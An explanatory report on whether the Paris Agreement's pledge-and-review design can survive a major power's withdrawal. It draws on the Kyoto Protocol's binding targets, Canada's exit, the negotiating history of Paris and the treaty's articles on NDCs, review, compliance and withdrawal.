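# Whether the Paris Agreement's pledge-and-review design survives major-power withdrawal

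## Pledges, binding targets and what it means for an agreement to survive an exit

The Paris Agreement is an international climate treaty that governments adopted in December 2015 and that came into force in November 2016. Its parties aim to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Under a design usually called pledge and review, each party sets its own climate target and plan, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. The parties then report on their targets and assess them together, but a party that misses its target faces no penalty. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, negotiators fixed emission targets for a group of richer countries, and the treaty obliged those countries to meet them. Both agreements rest on the UN climate convention of 1992 (UNFCCC), whose parties meet every year at a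 conference called the COP.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and it had rejoined by February 2021. The UN Secretary-General registered its second withdrawal on 27 January 2025, and it took effect a year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). Under a further notice, the country will leave the UNFCCC itself on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). No other country has left the agreement, which still has 194 parties. Apart from the United States, the only large emitter outside it is Iran, which never ratified it.

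Yearly greenhouse gas emissions rose about 11.5% between 2015 and 2025, from 48.6 to 54.1 billion tonnes. *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026), from the European Commission's EDGAR database, gives these figures, which exclude land use such as deforestation. Growth has slowed to an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest annual report. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, a large component of the total, may now be falling. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% drop this year, but the same researchers expect total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from land use, to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

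Whether the design has survived depends on whether survival is judged by membership, which stands at 194 parties, or by the emissions curve. The same ambiguity arises in any effort to keep many states and companies within one set of rules, including rules for the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models.

### Why each country is tempted to leave the work to others

A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cut alone, but every country benefits from the slightly cooler climate. *The Structure of the Climate Debate* (Tol, 2016) gives the standard economic account, in which emission reduction is a global public good, so each country does best by doing very little and hoping that others will do a lot.

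Some invented numbers show how the trap closes. Suppose that fifty equal countries each suffer one-fiftieth of the damage from climate change, and that each could make a cut that costs it $100 million and spares the world $1 billion of harm. A country that acts alone pays $100 million and gets back $20 million, so it declines. If all fifty act, each pays the same $100 million and gets back $1 billion. Everybody prefers the world in which all fifty act to the world in which none does. Yet whatever the other forty-nine do, any single country saves $80 million by holding back. Holding back while enjoying the benefit of others' efforts is free-riding. No government above the states can forbid it, and this is what makes climate a collective-action problem. (Economists have built formal models of the problem, and these come later.)

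Trade increases the temptation. Tol argues that business will move abroad if one country raises its energy prices and its trading partners do not, so a country will aim higher when it is confident that its neighbours will too. By the same reasoning, when a large party leaves, those that remain lose some of that confidence and may leave, pledge less or do less themselves. The risk of this reaction, called contagion, is the main reason to think that one exit could undo an agreement with nearly two hundred parties.

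Tol holds that nothing short of a world government would solve the free-riding problem, though he also thinks that pledge and review "sort-of-works", as it does when countries offer troops for a peacekeeping force or help in an epidemic. The record since 2015 is mixed. The UN Environment Programme's summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints, counts 63 countries that lowered their emissions over the past decade, by 1.8 billion tonnes in total, and 124 that raised theirs, by 7.2 billion. Free-riding theory does not easily explain the 63 reductions unless cutting emissions has become cheap or brings benefits at home. Lower costs probably explain a good part of them, since the Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in world energy demand. This makes the treaty's effect hard to judge, because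 a country will make a cut that pays for itself with or without Paris.

### Three meanings of "binding"

The German broadcaster DW (2026) calls Paris "a binding treaty", and Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) calls it legally binding. Tol writes that Paris discarded legally binding emission targets. These statements are consistent because people use "binding" for three separate matters: whether the instrument is a treaty under international law, whether the target in it is an obligation, and whether anyone enforces that target.

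| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the instrument a treaty? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the emission target an obligation? | Yes, for a group of richer countries | No. A party must submit a target and pursue measures towards it, but has no duty to reach it |
| Does anyone enforce the target? | On paper. A party that overshot had to make up 1.3 tonnes for each excess tonne in the next period | No. The compliance process is expressly non-punitive |

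Tol goes too far in writing that Kyoto's parties never agreed on sanctions, given the 1.3-tonne rule. But that rule had force only for a country that accepted a target for the following period, and a country could refuse one. Kyoto was therefore binding in two senses and only weakly binding in the third, enforcement, while Paris is binding in one. Below, a "binding target" means a target that a treaty obliges a party to meet, not a duty to submit a target and report on it.

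A country that leaves Paris sheds a duty to file plans and reports, whereas leaving a treaty with binding targets would end a legal duty to cut emissions. The United States could have stayed, missed its target and faced no penalty, so it gained rather little legally by leaving. The agreement also allows a party to withdraw on a year's notice once it has been in for three years. Amnesty International says the United States still has climate obligations under wider international law, citing a 2025 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. That may well be legally correct, but the opinion has no enforcement mechanism either.

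When missing a target has no consequences, the easiest way for a country to free-ride is to stay in the agreement and miss its target. A list of withdrawals will omit every country that does this.

### Participation, depth and compliance

How much an agreement achieves depends on how many parties join (participation), how much it requires beyond what they would do anyway (depth), and whether they do it (compliance). An agreement can do well on one of these and badly on another. In Tol's account, Kyoto had weak participation, since key countries stayed out, and little depth, so the countries with targets complied without much effort.

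A count of members measures only participation, and does so crudely because it gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. By that count, the US exit removed one party in 195, or about 0.5%, but the US produces 11.1% of the world's emissions. The count also does not measure depth, meaning how much a treaty requires of its members, so a treaty that required nothing might enrol every state and keep them all.

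Depth is the hardest of the three to measure, since nobody can observe what a country would have done without the agreement. One rough guide is the gap between what countries promise and what their existing policies will deliver. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projects warming of 2.8°C this century on current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out their NDCs in full, a difference of 0.3 to 0.5°C. This may understate the depth of Paris, because some current policies may be the result of earlier pledges. Pledges that go well beyond existing policies can still fall far short of what the temperature goal requires. According to Carbon Brief, UNEP's 2026 report found that the new NDCs would bring emissions 11 to 15% below their 2025 level by 2035, while even the lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut.

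### Five tests of survival

Survival can mean any of five things, each of which an exit might damage while leaving the others intact:

1. The treaty stays in force.
2. The other parties stay in it.
3. They keep filing and reviewing pledges.
4. The pledges do not weaken.
5. Emissions follow the pledges.

These tests of survival run roughly from easy to hard. The easiest is staying in force. Paris needed 55 parties with 55% of world emissions to take effect, but under the general law of treaties an agreement does not lapse merely because its membership later drops below the starting number. Keeping the other parties is only somewhat stronger evidence of survival, because membership without penalties demands little. Filing and reviewing pledges is harder because it takes staff, money and some political attention. It can also partly fail. In UNEP's October 2026 summary, only around two thirds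 of countries had submitted new pledges (NDCs).

A party's pledge has weakened if its new NDC is less ambitious than its previous one. The agreement also expects each NDC to go further than the last, which is often called the ratchet. An unchanged pledge therefore fails the ratchet even though it has not weakened. Comparing successive NDCs can also miss some of the damage from an exit. Suppose a government had planned to raise its target by ten percentage points but raises it by only two because a rival left. Contagion has occurred even though the new pledge is stronger than the old one. Detecting it requires evidence of what the government would otherwise have done, such as drafts, forecasts or negotiators' testimony.

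Emissions are the hardest test for the agreement to pass and the easiest to misread. Each party's emissions should be compared with its own pledge. The world total is a poor substitute, because some pledges allow emissions to grow and because emissions depend on much besides promises. A single year's figure is also weak evidence about a treaty. US emissions rose by 2.2% in 2025, the largest increase of any country in absolute terms. The Global Carbon Project attributes that year's jump in US coal emissions to expensive natural gas and cold weather, which weakens the case for blaming the withdrawal, and it expects the country's fossil emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026. The projected fall in world fossil emissions this year is partly due to the oil shock from the Iran conflict.

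A treaty can pass some tests of survival after an exit and fail others, as a hypothetical case shows. Ten countries that each emit 100 million tonnes a year sign a pledge-and-review treaty, and each promises to cut its emissions to 80 million within ten years. Then one leaves. The other nine express regret, stay in, and file their next pledges on time. Four repeat their promise of 80 million, but five, worried about competing with the country that left, now promise 90 million. The nine countries' combined promised cut falls from 180 million tonnes to 130 million. They hold their review conference and publish their reports, and ten years later they each emit 97 million tonnes, a combined cut of 27 million. The treaty is still in force, and someone who looked only at the membership list and filing record would see no damage beyond the departure itself. But the promised cuts shrank by more than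 a quarter, and the countries missed even their weaker pledges.

### What makes a party a major power

Only some exits would test a treaty in these ways. If a country with 0.1% of world emissions left, the others would have little reason to change their plans. In this report, a major power is a party with enough emissions, money or diplomatic influence that its departure could change what others think is worth doing.

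Emissions are the simplest to compare. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) sets out the shares from the EDGAR data, without land use:

| Party or country | Share of world emissions, 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 29.5% | +0.1% |
| United States | 11.1% | +2.2% |
| India | 8.3% | −0.2% |
| European Union | 5.8% | −0.2% |
| Russia | 4.8% | −0.1% |
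| Indonesia | 2.5% | +1.2% |

These six produce 62% of the total. Losing one of them has a direct effect large enough to show up in temperature projections. UNEP's 2025 report projected 0.3°C less warming under full delivery of the NDCs than the previous year's report had. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of that improvement, and the report estimated that the US withdrawal would cancel about another 0.1°C, which leaves only about 0.1°C of real improvement on these rounded figures. Any contagion would add to this direct effect.

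Losing a donor's money affects the agreement less directly. Most NDCs include a part that the country will carry out only on certain conditions, often that it receives finance or technical help from abroad. If a rich donor leaves and stops paying, recipients may not carry out the conditional part, and emissions would then be higher even though the pledges had not changed. The United States and the European Union have this financial influence, while India has much less despite its high emissions.

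A country's diplomatic weight is its ability to persuade others to join it. In 2016 the United States and China, which together produced almost 40% of world emissions, confirmed on the same day that they would sign the Paris Agreement. In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, called the United States "instrumental" in creating both the Paris Agreement and the UNFCCC. He had reason to flatter, since he was arguing against the US withdrawal from the UNFCCC, but few would dispute his account of the history.

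Some of that influence has outlasted US membership. In *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, Volcovici (2026) reported that the US government stayed away from the November conference in Antalya, while American lawmakers, governors and former officials filled the venues and promised that their country would return. Other governments have already seen it return once. If they regard the second absence as temporary too, they have less reason to weaken their own pledges than if they thought it was final. No other major power has left Paris, so there is no record of how the parties would respond to losing China, which emits more than two and a half times as much as the United States.

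## 1991 to 2012: Kyoto's binding targets and the countries that left them

Pledge and review is older than the Kyoto Protocol. When governments began negotiating a climate convention in 1991, most rich countries wanted it to set specific limits on emissions, but the United States did not. Japan's delegation suggested pledge and review as a compromise that June, according to *June 23, 1991* (2025), a post on the history blog All Our Yesterdays. Governments did not agree to the idea, and they tried binding targets first, under Kyoto. The United States then refused to join the protocol, so Kyoto shows how binding targets fared without a major power.

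### The first proposals for pledge and review

The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Compilation of Possible Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991), a UN collection of delegations' submissions, includes a Japanese proposal that each country publish a pledge within three months of ratifying the convention. The pledge would describe the country's past performance and its strategies for limiting emissions, with concrete measures for each sector, and give either a target or only an estimate of the resulting emissions. Britain similarly proposed that countries submit national "targets or strategies", with rich countries treating the stabilisation of carbon dioxide emissions as a guideline.

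Under this review, experts from other countries would send questionnaires, carry out surveys on site and write a public report on each country. They would assess whether the country was carrying out its pledge and whether the pledge was appropriate. Japan explained in the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's companion volume on mechanisms that it hoped publication would put countries under pressure from international opinion. Assessing whether pledges were appropriate went further than the Paris Agreement, whose rules forbid expert reviewers to judge whether a country's NDC is adequate.

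The European Community and the small island states thought voluntary pledges too weak and wanted targets and timetables for industrialised countries. Most developing countries agreed, provided that the targets did not apply to them (Sprinz, Luterbacher and colleagues, *International Relations and Global Climate Change*, 1996 review). At the June 1991 negotiating session, one delegation argued that pledge and review without commitments would not bring developed and developing countries closer together (Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee 1991). In Nairobi that September, however, many developing countries objected that even a duty to draw up national strategies would interfere in their domestic policy (Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee 1991).

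The United States refused any specific commitment, and because the talks worked by consensus, it had something close to a veto. The cost of cutting emissions explains only part of its refusal. Sprinz, Luterbacher and colleagues point out that stabilising emissions would have been easier for the United States than for Norway or Japan, and stress that economic and energy officials had taken charge of American climate policy. The 1992 convention therefore asked rich countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. It did require national reports, which expert teams went on to review, so a good part of Japan's proposed review survived.

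*All Our Yesterdays* concludes from this history that the Paris design "was always going to fail". That is too strong, because the critics of 1991 were forecasting how a system nobody had tried would perform.

### How Kyoto worked

At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, the parties decided that the convention's voluntary aim was inadequate and opened talks on binding targets, from which developing countries would be exempt. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* sets out the developing countries' argument that rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to solve it, while their own priority was escaping poverty. Germany had suggested different commitments for different groups of developing countries, but developing countries consistently rejected this, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks.

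The parties bargained hard over the targets and settled them late. The European Union proposed a 15% cut by 2010, but in August 1997 neither the United States nor Japan had made a formal offer. The parties adopted the protocol on 11 December, after a final session that ran through the night (see Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Report of the Third Conference of the Parties*, 1997). Thirty-eight countries received targets, which together amounted to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels.

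| Party | Target for 2008 to 2012, against 1990 | Share of industrialised countries' CO2 in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −7% | 36.1% |
| European Union (then 15 members) | −8% | 24.2% |
| Russia | 0% | 17.4% |
| Japan | −6% | 8.5% |
| Canada | −6% | 3.3% |
| Australia | +8% | 2.1% |
| New Zealand | 0% | 0.2% |

Each target was an emissions budget for the five years from 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted an 8% cut would receive allowances for 92 million tonnes a year, or 460 million in total. If it emitted 480 million, it could still comply by buying 20 million tonnes' worth of allowances from a country with some to spare, or credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. American negotiators had insisted on trading because it would let their country pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere.

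If the country did not cover its excess of 20 million tonnes, it would lose 1.3 times that amount, or 26 million tonnes, from its allowance for the next period. A compliance committee administered the rule. One branch gave advice, and a ten-member enforcement branch could impose the deduction, demand a recovery plan and bar the country from selling allowances. In 2008 the enforcement branch suspended Greece from trading because of defects in the Greek system for estimating emissions.

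A country could escape this penalty by refusing its next target, or offset it by negotiating a looser one. The protocol also required a formal amendment before any penalty became legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

### The United States refuses

In July 1997, five months before Kyoto, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It opposed any protocol that set new limits for rich countries unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period, and any that would seriously harm the American economy. The Berlin decision had already excluded new commitments for developing countries, so the administration went to Kyoto to negotiate a treaty that the Senate had rejected in advance. Ratification would have needed 67 Senate votes. *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017) recounts that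 President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate.

In March 2001 President George W. Bush told a group of senators that he opposed Kyoto for the same two reasons: it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and it would damage the economy. By 2000 American emissions had risen to about 14% above their 1990 level, so meeting the target of 7% below that level would have required cutting them by nearly a fifth in roughly a decade, or buying large amounts of allowances from abroad.

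The United States never became a party to Kyoto, so it did not formally leave. But other governments had accepted many American demands in the protocol's design because they expected the United States to join, and they now had to decide whether to go on without it.

### What Russia and Japan obtained

Kyoto would take effect once 55 parties had ratified it, provided that they included industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the other industrialised countries accounted for 63.9%, so the protocol could not take effect if countries with more than 8.9% also stayed out. Russia, with 17.4%, could block it alone. Japan, with 8.5%, could not do so alone but could together with either Canada or Australia.

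They used this position in the 2001 talks, mainly to obtain credit for carbon that their forests absorbed. Talks in The Hague had collapsed in November 2000, while the United States was still taking part, largely because the European Union would not accept generous forest credits. Eight months later, in Bonn, it accepted them. Japan could now claim credit for up to about 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from managing its forests, enough to cover nearly 4 percentage points of its 6% cut. Russia initially received a ceiling of about 65 million tonnes, but got it raised to about 121 million at talks in Marrakesh in November 2001. Japan and its allies also secured a delay in deciding whether penalties would be legally binding.

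Russia also gained outside the climate talks when the European Union agreed, at a summit in May 2004, to terms for Russian entry into the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said at the summit that this would help Russia's decision on Kyoto. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it came into force in February 2005.

These concessions are some of the best evidence that the American exit weakened Kyoto. The numerical targets stayed the same, but countries could now meet them with smaller cuts in emissions from industry and transport. One country, Australia, also clearly followed the American example. It refused to ratify in 2002, citing the absence of both the United States and developing countries, and joined only after a change of government in 2007. But the European Union, Japan, Russia and Canada all ratified after the United States had refused, which is evidence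 against the idea that one large exit makes the others give up.

### Did the remaining countries comply?

On paper, all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, examined the final data on these countries' emissions and traded allowances. Twenty-seven kept their emissions within their targets. The other nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, went over by only about 1% of all the emissions the protocol capped, and they bought enough allowances and credits to make up the difference.

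A country could comply with Kyoto without cutting its own emissions, as Japan did. Japan's emissions in 2008 to 2012 averaged 1.4% above the base year. Forest credits took off 3.9 percentage points and credits from abroad another 5.9, which gave Japan an official cut of 8.4%. Without the forest credits, the cut would have been only 4.5%, and Japan would have missed its target unless it had bought more credits.

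The group beat its combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but almost all of that margin came from the fall of the Soviet economy. When Russia and Ukraine agreed to stay at their 1990 levels, industrial collapse had already cut their emissions by more than a third. They received allowances for emissions they no longer produced, which critics called "hot air". Shishlov and colleagues put this surplus at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, or about 11 billion over the period. Japan bought some of its allowances from Ukraine.

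Shishlov and colleagues also estimate that the margin would have shrunk by about 1 billion tonnes a year if the United States and Canada had taken part. They correctly conclude that neither this nor the removal of the hot air would alone have pushed the group over its combined target. The two together would have, since subtracting both from 2.4 billion leaves a shortfall of 0.8 billion tonnes a year. With the two North American countries inside, the group could have complied only by relying on the Soviet surplus or by making cuts that it did not make.

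Universal compliance is therefore weak evidence that binding targets change behaviour. It does count against the view that governments will ignore a target once a rival has refused one, because several governments whose emissions exceeded their targets spent public money on allowances when they could have done nothing.

### Kyoto's effect on emissions

To tell whether Kyoto cut emissions, researchers must estimate what the same countries would have emitted without it. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) compared 40 countries between 1995 and 2007, some with targets and some without. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification, because governments that care about the climate may be more likely both to ratify Kyoto and to cut emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr reasoned that countries that favor multilateral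 treaties tended to join both Kyoto and the court, while joining a court should not itself change emissions.

Aichele and Felbermayr found that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. Its carbon footprint, which also counts emissions from making imported goods, did not fall. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. This is a form of leakage, in which cuts in one country cause emissions to rise in another, and on these figures it cancelled Kyoto's benefit to the climate. Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, reports that their later work reached the same conclusion.

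The cancellation may not have been complete. The data end in 2007, the year before the targets began to apply. China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before most ratifications, and its export boom would have raised imported emissions in rich countries whatever they did about Kyoto. The comparison with countries that had no targets removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

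Other researchers have compared each country with a weighted mix of countries without targets whose emissions followed a similar path before Kyoto. Nada Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, used a version of this method and found emissions about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, found very little sign of an effect among the major emitters with targets. Tol also cites work by Germà Bel and Stephan Joseph that attributes the fall in EU emissions more to weak economic growth than to climate policy. The 2008 financial crisis began just as the targets took effect.

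Kyoto's targets seem most likely to have cut domestic emissions modestly, perhaps by several per cent, with an unknown part of the cut lost to leakage. None of the estimated cuts comes close to offsetting growth elsewhere. World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without targets.

### Canada withdraws and others decline new targets

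Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2010 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011, the day after the Durban climate conference ended, the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said Canada would have to spend 14 billion Canadian dollars on allowances to comply. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period closed and long before the committee could rule on whether Canada had complied.

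Canada's reason for leaving is not obvious, because it had already said it would not take a second target, so there was no future allowance from which to deduct a penalty. But staying would have brought a formal finding that it had broken an international obligation. The target also had some weight in domestic law, because a 2007 act of parliament required the government to plan for meeting it. Parliament repealed the act in 2012. A binding target can evidently put pressure on a government even when the treaty's own penalty has no effect. Canada's government escaped that pressure by leaving, whereas under Paris it could have stayed and missed its target.

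Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties to the protocol but declined targets for the second period. At the 2010 COP in Cancún, Japan announced that it would not accept one under any circumstances, and Russia took the same position. New Zealand followed in November 2012, choosing a voluntary target under the UNFCCC instead. All three met their first targets. A count of withdrawals from Kyoto would therefore include only Canada, although by 2013 four of the countries with first-period targets had none for the second.

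The European Union, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and some others did accept targets for 2013 to 2020, in an amendment the parties adopted in Doha in December 2012. Together they produced only about 14% of the world's emissions. The amendment came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### Did binding targets fail because the United States left?

The timing does not fit well with the common explanation that the American exit caused the later refusals. After Bush announced the American refusal in 2001, the other large industrialised emitters ratified over the next three years, and every country that stayed to the end of the first period complied. The later refusals came nine to eleven years after his announcement. If the American exit caused them, it did so slowly, perhaps because governments found it harder each year to defend costs that a major competitor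 did not bear. This is plausible for Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States.

Japan explained its refusal by saying that Kyoto covered only about 27% of the world's energy-related emissions, since it limited neither the United States nor China. China had overtaken the United States in carbon dioxide emissions in about 2006 and emitted considerably more by 2010, so an American return to Kyoto would have covered less than half of the two countries' combined emissions. The exemption for developing countries such as China had also been one of the American reasons for staying out, so it helps explain both the American refusal and the later ones.

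Binding targets for China and India may not have been achievable in 1997. Developing countries had rejected much milder suggestions, and without the exemption there might have been no protocol at all. Tol goes further and argues that all the talks on binding targets between 1995 and 2013 were bound to fail because of free-riding. Economists had predicted this from models of stable coalitions, which are discussed later in this report. Tol's argument explains why so few countries took targets, but it is less able to explain why some governments paid to meet theirs.

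The Soviet surplus suggests another explanation, that Kyoto's targets were never severe enough to test whether binding rules work. The surplus kept allowances cheap, and Russia could comply without any climate policy. By the end of the first period, governments had learned that they could meet an easy target, and those facing a harder one had less reason to sign again. Canada, which left, came closest to a real test because its target was demanding and its government was unwilling to buy allowances to comply.

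With the United States outside the protocol and China exempt from its targets, the European Union faced the same situation as Japan, but it accepted a second target of a 20% cut. The EU, the protocol's largest remaining member, had already written that cut into its own laws in 2009, so the second round added an international obligation to an existing policy.

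## 2009 to 2016: how the Paris Agreement was built

By 2009 governments were negotiating what should follow the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period. Most wanted an agreement that also covered the United States, China and India. Reaching one took six more years, during which governments gave up bargaining over each other's targets and let each country choose its own.

### From Copenhagen to Paris

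The COP in Copenhagen in December 2009 produced the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text, instead of the new treaty many had hoped for. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the text among themselves. A handful of countries objected, so the conference only took note of it. The Accord asked countries to submit their own targets or lists of actions by the end of January 2010. The United States offered to cut emissions by about 17% from its 2005 level by 2020, and China offered to emit 40 to 45% less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output.

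Jacob Werksman, who was a lead negotiator for the European Union, describes Copenhagen as a spectacular failure in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2020). The EU had wanted binding targets. But the Copenhagen method lasted, and at Cancún in 2010 the parties wrote it into COP decisions, which are not legally binding. Daniel Bodansky, a law professor who once coordinated climate policy at the US State Department, observes in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016) that the Copenhagen Accord bitterly disappointed people, but they celebrated the Cancún decisions a year later because they had come to expect less.

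The 2011 COP in Durban opened talks on an agreement for the years after 2020. The European Union and the small island states wanted a new treaty, while India wanted to keep the option of another COP decision. Bodansky counts the United States among the supporters of a treaty, whereas Werksman remembers it as wanting something in between. The conference overran by more than 36 hours before delegates agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Nobody could say what the last option meant, so both sides could accept it. Probably more important, the mandate also stated that the result would apply to all parties, which removed the exemption for developing countries that the US Senate had objected to in 1997.

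In Warsaw in 2013, the parties had to choose a word for what each country would submit. Many of them thought "commitments" implied something binding, so they settled on "contributions". Werksman says they chose it because it was devoid of meaning. He thinks the choice made it less likely that the targets would be binding, but more likely that the treaty around them would be. That seems right, since a government that fears a binding target has less reason to resist a treaty without one. The parties also invited countries to submit their plans well before the Paris conference, by March 2015 if they were ready.

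In March 2014, New Zealand proposed that countries be legally required to submit a schedule for reducing emissions and to follow rules on accounting, reporting and review, but not be legally bound by the schedule's content. Todd Stern, the chief US climate negotiator, called this the most interesting proposal on the table, according to Science Media Centre's *NZ climate proposal supported by US* (2014). The Paris Agreement follows the proposal closely.

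Stern later claimed much of the credit for his own government. In *Testimony of Special Envoy for Climate Change Todd D. Stern*, Stern (2015) told a Senate subcommittee that the United States had proposed the structure of nationally determined targets. He was addressing sceptical senators, though, and Japan had suggested something similar in 1991. He also said that the United States had pressed for early submission because scrutiny would push countries to do their best. More than 150 countries had submitted plans by the time he testified, over 100 of them developing countries. But the scrutiny was informal, as governments never agreed to review each other's plans one by one before Paris, and the UN climate secretariat only added up their combined effect.

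### The argument over binding targets

The European Union believed, for reasons Bodansky sets out, that a legal duty would change what governments did even if nobody enforced it. Treaties usually need a legislature's approval, so joining one shows wider support at home. Officials tend to take legal duties more seriously than political promises, and other governments judge a breach more harshly. A legal duty also gives campaigners something to hold their government to.

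The United States replied that if targets were binding, fewer countries would join and those that did would pledge less. Stern argued that many countries would offer low targets if they feared the consequences of missing them. Kyoto gives some support to both sides, since several governments paid to meet their targets and others refused to take new ones. Bodansky concludes that empirical studies have not settled whether legal force makes agreements more effective. He adds that regular review can work without legal force, citing the non-binding Helsinki Declaration of 1975. Its review conferences drew attention to the Soviet bloc's human rights record and helped campaigners there organise.

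By the time of the Paris conference, nearly everyone accepted that the agreement itself would be a treaty, but countries still disagreed about what it would oblige them to do about their NDCs. A duty to "achieve" NDCs would have recreated Kyoto's targets, which China and India rejected as firmly as the United States did. The European Union therefore asked for a duty to "implement" NDCs, and the United States refused that too.

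The compromise relied on a legal distinction between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A builder who contracts to deliver a house has an obligation of result, whereas a doctor has an obligation of conduct to treat the patient with proper care, whether or not the patient recovers. The Paris negotiators made submitting an NDC an obligation of result, and working towards its targets at most an obligation of conduct.

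### How the agreement works

The finished treaty, UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, has 29 articles. Article 2 sets the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C. This goal is collective, and no article divides the necessary cuts among the parties. Article 4 adds two more collective aims, that world emissions peak as soon as possible and that removals, for instance by forests, balance the remaining emissions in the second half of the century.

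Article 4 also requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs that it intends to achieve, and to submit one every five years. Parties must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their NDCs. Werksman reads this last duty as binding on each party. Bodansky doubts it, because the provision refers to "Parties", while the duty to prepare NDCs applies to "Each Party", and because it requires them only to pursue measures.

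The same article contains the ratchet, under which each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The negotiators wrote "will" rather than "shall", and they set no measure of progression or ambition. A party may adjust its NDC at any time to raise its ambition, and the article does not expressly forbid lowering it. NDCs are kept in a public registry outside the treaty, so a government can replace its own without amending the agreement or getting anyone's consent.

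Governments could also choose the form of their targets. In the first round, the European Union set a target for 2021 to 2030, the United States set one for 2025 alone, and China promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The reporting rules are important because such different pledges are hard to compare.

Under Article 13, each party must publish an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its NDC every two years, with more latitude for the poorest countries and small islands. Technical experts review the reports and point out areas for improvement, and the party then answers questions from other governments. The article requires this process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". The system applies to China as well as the United States, whereas Kyoto's detailed reporting applied only to industrialised countries. Werksman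 considers this common system perhaps the agreement's most important achievement.

Article 14 sets up a global stocktake of collective progress. The parties held the first in 2023 and will hold another every five years. The stocktake is tied to the ratchet because governments learn how far they have fallen short together, then submit new NDCs "informed by" the result two years later. But it does not assign the shortfall to individual countries, so if the pledges add up to half of the necessary cut, every government can agree that the total is too small and still maintain that its own share is fair.

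Article 15 sets up a committee of experts to promote compliance. Under rules the parties adopted in 2018, its twelve members can open a case on their own initiative when a party fails to submit an NDC or a required report. They can offer advice, recommend an action plan or publish a finding that the party did not file. They may not examine what the NDC contains, so they cannot act against a government that files a weak target on time.

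Article 27 forbids reservations, so a party cannot join on special terms. Under Article 28, a party can give notice of withdrawal once the agreement has been in force for it for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect at least one year later. The agreement came into force for the United States on 4 November 2016, so the earliest it could give notice was 4 November 2019 and the earliest it could leave was 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election.

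This delay protects the agreement less than it seems to. A country that rejoins becomes a party again thirty days after filing the papers, much faster than it can leave. The three-year waiting period had also ended well before President Trump's second term began in January 2025, so his government had to give only one year's notice. A country could always avoid the three-year wait by leaving the UNFCCC, which automatically takes it out of Paris too. The convention has the same waiting periods, but its three years had ended in the 1990s, so in 2017 the United States could have left both within about a year.

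### One pledge through a five-year cycle

Japan's record shows how the cycle works. The targets below are cuts from the 2013 level, and the target years are Japanese fiscal years.

| Date | Step in the cycle | What Japan did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Plan before the Paris conference | Offered a 26% cut by 2030 |
| November 2016 | Ratification | The plan became its first NDC |
| March 2020 | First five-year round | Submitted 26% again |
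| October 2021 | Optional strengthening | Raised the target to 46% |
| December 2023 | Global stocktake | Took part with the other parties |
| Late 2024 | First two-yearly report under Article 13 | Reported emissions up to 2022, about 23% below 2013 |
| February 2025 | Second five-year round | Offered 60% by 2035 and 73% by 2040 |

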